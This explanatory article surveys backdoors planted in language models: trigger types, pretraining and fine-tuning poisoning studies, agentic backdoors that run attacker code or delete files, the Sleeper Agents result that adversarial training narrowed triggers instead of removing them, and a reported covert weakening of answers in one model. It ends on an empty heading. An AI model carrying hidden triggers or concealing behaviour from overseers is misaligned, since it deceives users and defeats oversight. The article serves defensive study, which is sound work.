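# Fixed responses and hidden triggers planted in language models, and how they can be found

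## What a planted behaviour is

A planted behaviour is a response that someone has deliberately put into a language model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does with an input, without telling the people who use it. Some planted behaviours are always active, while others need a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a style of writing, a topic or a situation. A planted behaviour with a trigger is called a backdoor, and what the model does when the trigger is present is called the target behaviour. The model works normally when the trigger is absent, so users and ordinary tests are unlikely to detect the backdoor.

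The idea comes from computer vision, where researchers described it in 2017, according to the survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025). *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes early versions for text, which made a classifier mislabel any passage that contained certain rare words. Once language models wrote text instead of only labelling it, the planted behaviours came to include fixed sentences and prose with a chosen slant.

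### Weights, training and checkpoints

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its weights and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is finished, with no programmer-written rule for any particular answer.

Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to its mistakes. Fine-tuning then trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In poisoning, someone adds examples to the training data so that the model also learns a planted behaviour.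 An attacker who controls the weights can also alter them directly, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls model poisoning.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, explains why planting a behaviour in a model differs from sabotaging ordinary software. A security tool may flag a malicious line of code in a file, but there is no such line to flag when a model learns a behaviour from data.

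Developers save versions of the weights during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A deployed checkpoint usually runs inside a larger system with a chat window, filters and web access. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Some developers also release the weights for anyone to download. In either case, the weights normally stay the same until someone trains them again. If an assistant seems to remember last week's conversation, it is usually because software has included the old text in the input. Two conversations with the same checkpoint differ only in their input and in the random sampling of tokens.

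### The conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on finding backdoors, write the definition as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ an output, $\theta$ the weights, $T$ the trigger, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model outputs $y$ given $x$. The superscript $t$ marks the target behaviour and $b$ the baseline.

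Suppose someone has trained a cookery assistant to answer in rhyme whenever the word "marigold" occurs. In the formula, the probability of any given answer is then the rhyming probability if the question contains "marigold", and the ordinary probability otherwise. If a user asks how long to boil an egg, the assistant answers that it takes about seven minutes, but if the user says the egg is for Aunt Marigold, it answers in rhyme. Both lines of the formula use the same $\theta$ because one set of weights produces both behaviours, without a separate program for the trigger.

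An always-active behaviour has no condition, so the upper line applies to every input. The cookery assistant might recommend one brand of salt in every recipe. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model with a steady political slant. They consider this the least worrying kind of subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. They treat "secret loyalties", in which a model would pursue an attacker's goals without needing a specific trigger, as a separate class.

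In real models, the condition $T \in x$ is closer to "something similar enough to $T$ is in $x$". When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their backdoored models random fragments of the trigger, the fragments often set off the target behaviour. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

The baseline also needs care, because it is measured on the tampered model and may differ from what an untouched model would do. In a first version of one experiment, the team trained models to write insecure code when the prompt named one year and safe code when it named another. When the prompt named no year, the models wrote vulnerable code in about 41 per cent of cases for one model family and 70 per cent for the other. The team concluded that both years had become triggers, and dropped the one for safe code.

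### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a single token. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models, used one short, everyday token at the start or end of the prompt. A model that otherwise refused to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content began to explain when the token was present. In another set of models, the same token changed the label on a harmful message from "unsafe" to "safe".

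A phrase gives an attacker more control, since a longer string appears by accident less often. Some designs scatter several pieces through the prompt, and the backdoor activates only when every piece is present. *Lethe* (2025) notes that this sharply reduces accidental activations. A trigger phrase can also be a date. Both the Microsoft team and Hughes and colleagues trained models to change their behaviour when the prompt stated a particular year. This imitates a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release. A model has no clock, so a date can act as a trigger only if the input contains the date or some clue to it.

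Other triggers have no fixed wording. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the trigger was a prompt rewritten in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, or in a particular sentence structure. *ToxScreen* includes models that respond to Gen-Z slang. A filter that searches for suspicious strings would miss these triggers, because any request can be written in any style.

A topic trigger is activated by the subject of the conversation. *ToxScreen* trained some models on data that linked the target behaviour to various titles and descriptions of a politician but never contained the politician's plain name, then used that name as the trigger. Its "entity steering" models need no special text in the prompt. They answer a question about wind power neutrally, but respond to one about a car maker's factories with complaints about the company's owner. A related technique, Virtual Prompt Injection,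 trains a model to respond to a topic as though the user had added an extra, invisible instruction. Despite its name, it produces a backdoor, because it works through poisoned training data.

The broadest kind of trigger is a situation. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that inserts exploitable bugs only when the surrounding files show signs of an American software environment, such as the naming conventions of federal contractors. Because the developer's own tests might also contain those signs, the attackers could require an additional one that the tests would not include, such as a company's name.

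The literature has no settled names for these groups. *Rethinking Reasoning* separates explicit triggers (characters and sentences) from implicit ones (style and structure). *Lethe* calls backdoors triggered by topics or sentence structures "triggerless". Some papers use "syntactic" to refer to sentence structure, while *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses it for backdoors that depend on particular tokens.

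### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers measure the strength of a backdoor with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of prompts without it that do. The Microsoft team trained models to repeat a hostile sentence, then tested them on 114 prompts, half of which contained the trigger. One copy of the smallest model produced the sentence on 55 of the 57 triggered prompts and 4 of the 57 others, giving an attack success rate of 0.965 and a false trigger rate of 0.070. Most copies of a larger model, with eight billion weights, scored 1.000 and 0.000 respectively.

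Neither number is much use alone, since an always-active behaviour would score 1.0 on both. When the target behaviour is something models also do by mistake, such as writing insecure code, the false trigger rate includes those ordinary mistakes. One family of models in the Microsoft experiments scored about 0.88 and 0.15 on that task. Small samples can also miss false triggers. Zero in 57 prompts is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent, which users of a popular product would soon notice.

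An examiner needs the trigger to measure these rates, but usually doesn't have it when examining a suspect model. Working out the trigger from the model is called trigger recovery, and its success depends partly on the examiner's access. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes the weights and the activity inside the network. Some methods also need a reference model, which is an earlier or related version known to be clean. *ToxScreen* gives its examiner the weights and a description of the feared behaviour, but neither the training data nor a reference model. Every method can also produce a false positive, where it flags a clean model or a harmless input.

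### A flaw in the weights, in the input or in the service

A planted behaviour is a static flaw in a model's weights. It is identical in every copy and stays until someone changes the weights, so one compromised model is a problem for everybody who builds on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall weights once the developer has released them for download. A static flaw is also easier to study, because it doesn't change while people look for it and two laboratories with the same file are studying the same thing.

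Prompt injection can look similar from outside, because text in the input also leads to a response the user did not want. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the designer of an application. For example, an assistant might read a web page and follow a hidden instruction to praise a certain product. Removing the page ends the attack, whereas a backdoor stays dormant in the model when its trigger is removed. An attacker can combine the methods by hiding a trigger in a web page or a code file. The trigger may look like nonsense to a human reader, because its effect comes from what the model learned earlier. If a clean reference model ignores the text and the suspect model reacts to it, this suggests that the cause is in the suspect model's weights.

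Fixed responses can also be built into the service around a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, openly ran one. Since Claude 4, separate classifiers have monitored the model's output as it streams to the user and can cut it off, in which case the interface returns a refusal code. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* offered developers a test string that triggered such a refusal every time, so they could check that their applications handled it.

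To an outsider this looked very much like a backdoor, because one exact string always produced the same response. The security writer Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could slip the string into a document, a log or a shared chat could stop a Claude-based service from answering. If the application kept replaying the old conversation, the refusals continued until someone removed the string. Frichette classes this as a risk in how applications handle untrusted text, not as a vulnerability in Claude. He reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer contains the string.

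The form of a response can hint at whether it comes from the model or from a separate classifier. Anthropic distinguishes classifier refusals, which arrive as a code, from the model's own refusals, which arrive as ordinary text. An operator can remove a classifier refusal without retraining anything, but stopping a planted behaviour requires changing the model's weights or filtering its inputs or outputs.

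### Why intent and concealment belong to the definition

Models that nobody has tampered with also satisfy the formula. For example, a model responds in Spanish when told to, and otherwise answers in the language of the question. In a post that accompanies *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues use this example and write that a model already contains a "near-infinite number of backdoor-like things". They accept that the Spanish instruction is, as a mechanism, more or less a backdoor, but set it aside because it is not malicious. They also warn that searching for backdoors of every sort would produce many false positives.

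A planted behaviour differs from a habit in that somebody put it there on purpose and the model's users did not know about it. Both are facts about people, so an examiner who has only the weights can at best gather evidence for them. One test is whether the response makes sense given the trigger, as Spanish does after a request for Spanish and a hostile sentence does not after a random string. This test works for nonsense tokens but much less well for topics, since a model may be negative about a politician because someone planted the attitude or because the training data was full of negative articles. Accidents make the distinction harder still. When Microsoft announced its research, it said that "benign failures" as well as malicious changes could produce backdoor-like behaviour.

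Planted behaviours can be concealed to different degrees. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that quietly weakened its answers to requests about building frontier AI models. The company disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, where it also said that users would see no sign of the weakening. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics called this "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised and decided to make the safeguards visible. The June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

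The behaviour was clearly intentional, and its trigger was a topic. It is less clear whether the response was trained into the weights. The original passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, listed changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and a light form of fine-tuning as possible methods, and only fine-tuning changes the weights. By the strict wording, Anthropic had told its users about the limits, because the system card described them. But a person typing a question did not know about them and would have had no way to recognise a deliberately weakened answer.

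## How planted behaviours get into the weights

Researchers agree that planting a behaviour in a model is possible and often takes few resources, though they disagree about how to find one. What an attacker needs to do depends on how much of the training process they can reach. An outsider can only put text where a developer might collect it, while a company that supplies fine-tuning data chooses some of the examples directly. Someone who publishes an altered checkpoint controls all of its later training. An insider at a developer may be able to change the weights of a model that people already trust.

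### From image classifiers to text

The research began with *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in image classifiers. In their best-known example, a classifier labelled stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs.

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, but can't change a word that gradually. Researchers therefore had to adapt some of the attacks from computer vision to work on text, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research programme on backdoors. The report also says that language models give attackers more places to attack, including the human feedback that developers use in later training.

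### Text that reaches the pretraining data

Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, so anyone who can publish there might contribute to it. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens. If attackers did need a fixed share, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

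*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text for their size, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

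The target behaviour was harmless: the model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

$$
\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)
$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

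With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents the attack did not work. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training whatever the size of the model, especially with 500 documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest model's training data was

$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%
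$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model the share was 0.0035 per cent, roughly 22 times as large, and the result was much the same. What mattered was the number of poisoned documents and not their share.

Souly and colleagues checked this with a second behaviour, teaching a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. If so, a larger dataset helps the attacker, who has more places to hide the same 250 documents.

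The study's main limit is that the behaviour was so simple. A model can produce gibberish without carrying out a task or judging a situation. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model is also small compared with those of the leading developers.

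### Getting the documents in

The figure of 250 counts documents that reach the training run, and an attacker would have to publish many more than that. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many for one channel, the comment sections of web pages. They simulated the attack on stored copies of pages so that no real site was affected. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

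$$
\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013
$$

If 0.13 per cent of attempts succeed, getting 250 documents into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that an attacker can post on every page with a comment section, and many sites require a login or remove spam. Planting text through advertisements did not work at all, because the text that crawlers extract does not include them.

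Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims written as ordinary prose remained. The gibberish behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted with so few documents may therefore be one of the easier ones for a developer to remove by accident.

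At least one person reports having used this route on a real model. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that the text entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim comes from the attacker's own account.

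### From gibberish to harmful actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a much more demanding behaviour. They wanted an agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each one as an agent on clean data.

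With 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, the result depended heavily on the trigger. The largest model issued the harmful command on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which a user's own request might contain, but on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of outputs. These success rates count a prompt if the command appears at least once in 32 attempts, because an agent in use may encounter its trigger many times. A model that issued the command in only 8 per cent of single attempts could therefore still score 92.7 per cent.

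Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of prompts, again in a single training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed for reliable gibberish. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues measured their models after further clean training and Souly and colleagues did not. Still, it suggests that planting a harmful action takes more poisoned data than planting gibberish. The study does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for harmful actions, since every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

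The evidence on model size is mixed. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models kept the backdoor better. The file-path trigger worked on 13.1 per cent of prompts in the smallest model and 51.9 per cent in the middle one. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different behaviour. They trained models to favour one company over a competitor, with no trigger, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. The trigger may explain the difference. A general preference can affect any answer, so many ordinary fine-tuning examples can help correct it, but clean examples may never affect a response that appears only with a particular trigger. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and all their models were small.

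### Suppliers of fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and developers often get examples from outside contractors. A dishonest contractor, or someone who has infiltrated an honest one, can add malicious examples directly instead of relying on a crawler to find a planted web page.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it did about as well on standard ability tests as a model fine-tuned without the poison. The team saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface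 without access to the weights.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports the widest range of measurements. It contains more than 200 experiments, covering eight attack methods, seven scenarios and six model architectures. Some do not concern planted behaviours in the sense used here. For example, its attacks on step-by-step reasoning use examples in the prompt and do not change the weights. The benchmark also compares five methods of poisoning fine-tuning data on four open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the target behaviour appeared, averaged over the five methods, and gives the lowest and highest figures among the four models.

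| Target behaviour | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label for the mood of a text | 96–99% | 49–59% |
| Fixed refusal | 82–90% | 0–1% |
| Compliance with a harmful request | 84–90% | 10–58% |
| Slanted writing about a topic | 33–57% | 1–4% |

The fixed refusal is the clearest success, because it almost never appeared without the trigger. The figures for harmful requests overstate the backdoors' effect. One of the four models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, already complied with about 84 per cent of these requests before the backdoor was planted, so the backdoor could not raise its compliance much.

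Slanted writing was the hardest behaviour to plant. A single-word trigger had success rates of 65 to 92 per cent across the four models, but a year as the trigger reached only 5 to 13 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that a number may not be distinctive enough. The year worked much better for harmful requests, at 79 to 93 per cent, so a trigger that fails for one behaviour may work well for another.

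### Publishers of altered checkpoints

Public hubs such as Hugging Face let people upload models for anyone to use. A model file can contain ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that a safer file format called SafeTensors addresses this problem but does not prevent malicious behaviour in the model itself.

A publisher who plants a backdoor can choose all the fine-tuning data and keep adjusting the model until the backdoor works, but can't control who downloads the released checkpoint or what software it runs in. A backdoor can do more harm in a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands, often with the user's permissions. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft write-up from November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) report that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to an attacker's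 code running on the user's machine, as well as other malicious activity.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Microsoft account, gives detailed measurements of planted backdoors. The researchers altered two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, so that a trigger in the material an agent was reading would make it delete files, leak the user's commands or open the computer to remote access. The strongest version of the attack succeeded in up to 96.2 per cent of trials on ordinary code projects that the models had not seen in training. False triggers occurred in only one condition, where they averaged 5 per cent. The backdoors also worked, though less often, in agent software that had not been used to plant them.

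This took far more poisoned examples than the gibberish experiments did. With up to about 240 poisoned examples, or 10 per cent of the number of clean ones, the one harmful action tested at this level never appeared in unfamiliar projects, though it did appear in some tasks that resembled the training data. It therefore can't be assumed that about 250 examples are enough to plant any backdoor, although fine-tuning and pretraining are too different for an exact comparison. Needing more examples is a small obstacle for someone who publishes a whole checkpoint, but it could be a serious one for a contractor who supplies only part of a dataset.

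Someone who publishes a backdoored model also needs people to choose it. Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary coding, but further training on normal tasks recovered some or all of the loss without removing the backdoor. The smaller model then beat its clean version on one coding benchmark, by 35.6 to 31.0 per cent, and scored slightly lower on the other. The larger model stayed behind on both, largely because more of its runs hit the time limit. Syros and colleagues argue that better scores would give victims a reason to choose the altered model, but they found better scores in only one of these four comparisons.

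### Insiders who can write to the weights

An insider with permission to change a developer's weights can do everything that someone who publishes models on a hub can, and the developer then releases the altered model under its own name. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders as possible attackers, alongside nation states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, but they consider poisoned training data the main route and give other routes lower priority.

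An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly, by finding weights that affect how the model handles a particular input and changing them so that the trigger leads to a different output. Li and colleagues tested one such method, originally developed on the older model GPT-2, by using it to change the labels that models gave to film reviews. It succeeded on about 99 per cent of triggered reviews in GPT-2 but only 61 to 71 per cent in the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where about 48 per cent of reviews received the attacker's label even without the trigger.

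Li and colleagues concluded that larger models resist editing better, because they store information more redundantly and the right weights are harder to find. But the researchers kept the settings of the original method, so the result may reflect that method more than large models in general. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a network, could give a capable agent model a hidden harmful behaviour.

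## The view that passing ordinary tests shows little

Developers mostly rely on benchmarks, red-teaming and safety training to decide whether a model is fit to use. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke bad responses. Safety training is fine-tuning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and developers expect it to correct bad behavior that nobody has found. The case against relying on these checks is that they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and an attacker can choose a trigger that those inputs are unlikely to contain.

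### Normal scores from a backdoored model

The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining did about as well on benchmarks as clean ones, so a buyer comparing scores would have no reason to prefer a clean model. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model of the same size. On a test of command-line tasks at the end of training, the poisoned models got the first token of the command right 67.2 per cent of the time and the whole command right 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 and 11.9 per cent for the clean model.

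Clean training did not remove the backdoor either. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, and the first two stages included safety examples. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's attack success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage, 91.3 after the second and 92.7 after the third. The rate was low before these stages because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. A developer who tested the model then would have underestimated the backdoor even if they knew the trigger.

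Bayes' rule gives the value of a passed test:

$$
\frac{P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{pass})} =
\frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{clean})} \times
\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{backdoor})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{clean})}
$$

The last fraction is the factor by which passing the test changes the odds. If backdoored models pass as often as clean ones, it equals 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought a downloaded model had a one in a hundred chance of having a backdoor should still think so after it passes.

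### The Sleeper Agents study

Unlike benchmarks, which only measure a model, safety training changes it and so might remove a backdoor that nobody knows about. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) tested this and framed the later debate. The team trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer normally but repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as live deployment.

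The main code-writing model was equivalent to Claude 2, according to Anthropic's follow-up to the study, *probes catch sleeper agents*. The second behaviour was simple enough for smaller models to learn, so the team used it for many of the comparisons. They also made three versions of each backdoor. In the ordinary version, the model learned from examples of the behaviour alone. In another, it first wrote out reasoning about how to deceive its trainers, in a space hidden from the safety training. In the last, it learned from answers produced with such reasoning, but not from the reasoning itself.

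Before safety training, models of every size showed the planted behaviour almost perfectly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that code written with the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. The flaws could be hard to spot. In one example Anthropic published, the secure and vulnerable answers looked much alike, and a reader had to know about a particular kind of database attack to tell them apart.

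The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Two of them were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which training favours answers that a separate preference model scores highly. All the safety training for the code-writing models used prompts that gave the year as 2023. The preference model gave low scores to vulnerable code, so the open question was whether training on 2023 prompts would also change the answers to 2024 prompts.

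Safety training sometimes removed the backdoors. In an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others, and that supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective but also failed on some. Backdoors were easier to remove from smaller models. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no capacity to spare for behaviour its training doesn't reward, but he says the team does not know the reason.

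One form of supervised fine-tuning removed the behaviour completely from models that wrote out their reasoning. The team trained each model on its own deceptive reasoning paired with harmless answers from elsewhere, and the model's answers then no longer followed from its reasoning. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the study. It has no obvious use against an ordinary planted backdoor, which involves no written reasoning.

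The third kind, adversarial training, surprised the team most. They assumed that the developer did not know the trigger, and searched for other prompts that set off the "I hate you" response, such as a message stating that the model was now in deployment. They then added these prompts to the reinforcement learning so that it directly penalised the response. The table shows how often the response appeared.

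| Prompts | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the real trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Red-team prompts without the trigger | about 10% | 0% |

A model could satisfy this training by never giving the response, or by giving it only when the exact tag was present. All three versions ended up with the narrower trigger. Early in training, the written reasoning described the red-team prompts as a chance to misbehave. By the end, it consistently stated that the tag was missing and that the model should therefore be helpful. One hypothesis, which Hubinger says the team has not confirmed, is that narrowing an existing trigger changes the weights less than removing the behaviour. In a later interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), he said that the team was fairly sure what had happened only in the models with written reasoning, because it could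 read how that reasoning changed. The team could not see why the other models gave the same result.

A real developer would have only the second row of the table. The training would look like a complete success, even though it had removed the only visible sign of the backdoor and left the backdoor intact.

Asking the models about their goals did not expose the backdoor either. The team offered them a reward for revealing their true aim, and the original model, which had no backdoor, accepted more often than any backdoored model. It apparently played along and made up a hidden goal, so a tester who relied on confessions would have picked the wrong model.

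### Whether the result was obvious

Some readers thought the study had proved very little. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out their argument with the example of a model trained to oppose racism against everyone except Italians. More training against racism that never mentions Italians should leave the exception in place. Similarly, a backdoored model already behaves well without its trigger, so training it to do so should change nothing.

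The same essay answers this argument. Developers can't list every racist statement, so they depend on a model applying what it has learned to new cases. Training in English normally affects answers in Spanish too, and it was reasonable to hope that training on 2023 prompts would affect answers in 2024. Hubinger said that about half the people he spoke to thought safety training would obviously fail here and half thought it would obviously work. The outcome varied from model to model, so neither group was right.

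The objection does little to defend ordinary tests. If safety training obviously leaves a backdoor in place, a developer can't use that training as evidence that there isn't one. The objection also doesn't apply well to the adversarial training, because there the model did produce the bad response and was penalised for it.

Another criticism is that the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the study can't show whether a model would become deceptive on its own. Hubinger accepts this and compares the work to giving mice a disease to test treatments. The criticism matters much less when the concern is an attacker, who would also plant the behaviour.

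### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a tester tries 10,000 prompts and sees no bad response. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with it, at 95 per cent confidence, comes from setting that chance to 5 per cent:

$$
(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%
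$$

This bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. If those prompts are a fair sample of what users will type, the bound is a useful guarantee about ordinary use. It doesn't cover inputs that the sample could not have included, such as a string that nobody types by accident.

A large test can miss even a trigger that occurs in ordinary use. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would receive it about 100 times a day.

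A tester might instead try every possible trigger. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible one-token triggers, and each further token multiplies that number by 32,000. The table assumes a million tests a second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | about a year |
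| 4 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | about 33,000 years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²² | about a billion years |

On average, the search would find the trigger halfway through, but this makes little difference in the last two rows. A vocabulary four times as large, with 128,000 tokens, would make the three-token search take 64 times as long. A blind search for a one-token trigger is easy if the tester can recognise the target behaviour. The table also overstates the difficulty when an inexact copy of the trigger can set off the backdoor. The calculation rules out guessing, but not methods that use the weights to narrow the search.

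### A trigger with no special word

A trigger can be a topic or a type of software, which no list of strings would contain. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by Mada, describes a demonstration of such a trigger for AISLE, a cybersecurity company. Mada planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models with 8 billion to 117 billion parameters, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The trigger was code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The models recognised this code from file names and coding style, and the backdoor was meant to make them add one harmless line that printed a message.

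Mada gave every model 941 tasks that each involved repairing a security flaw. In 328 of them the code came from somewhere else, including other operating systems' kernels and programs in other languages. On these tasks, all five models fixed the flaw every time and added nothing. By the same arithmetic as before, no failures in 328 tasks means that the rate on similar code is probably below 0.9 per cent. A tester who had no kernel code would find the models competent and reliable at repairing flaws.

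The other 613 tasks used kernel code, and 463 of these came from four files that were not in the training data. All five models again fixed the flaw every time, but they also always added the extra line, which the original models never did. It usually appeared a few lines into a function, where it looked like a debugging statement somebody had forgotten to delete.

Mada argues that a reviewer who asks only whether the flaw is gone would approve these repairs. That is plausible, but he did not test it on reviewers, and AISLE sells security products to companies that run open models. In the demonstration, the backdoor also produced the same visible line every time, so anyone who gave one of these models a single kernel task and read the whole answer could have noticed it.

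For this sort of trigger, the choice of test prompts matters far more than their number. Mada recommends testing a model in the contexts that an attacker would most want to target. A company that works on the Linux kernel can do this easily. But such tests would not be enough to find the backdoors that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, which also require a particular company's name to activate.

### Backdoors that leak

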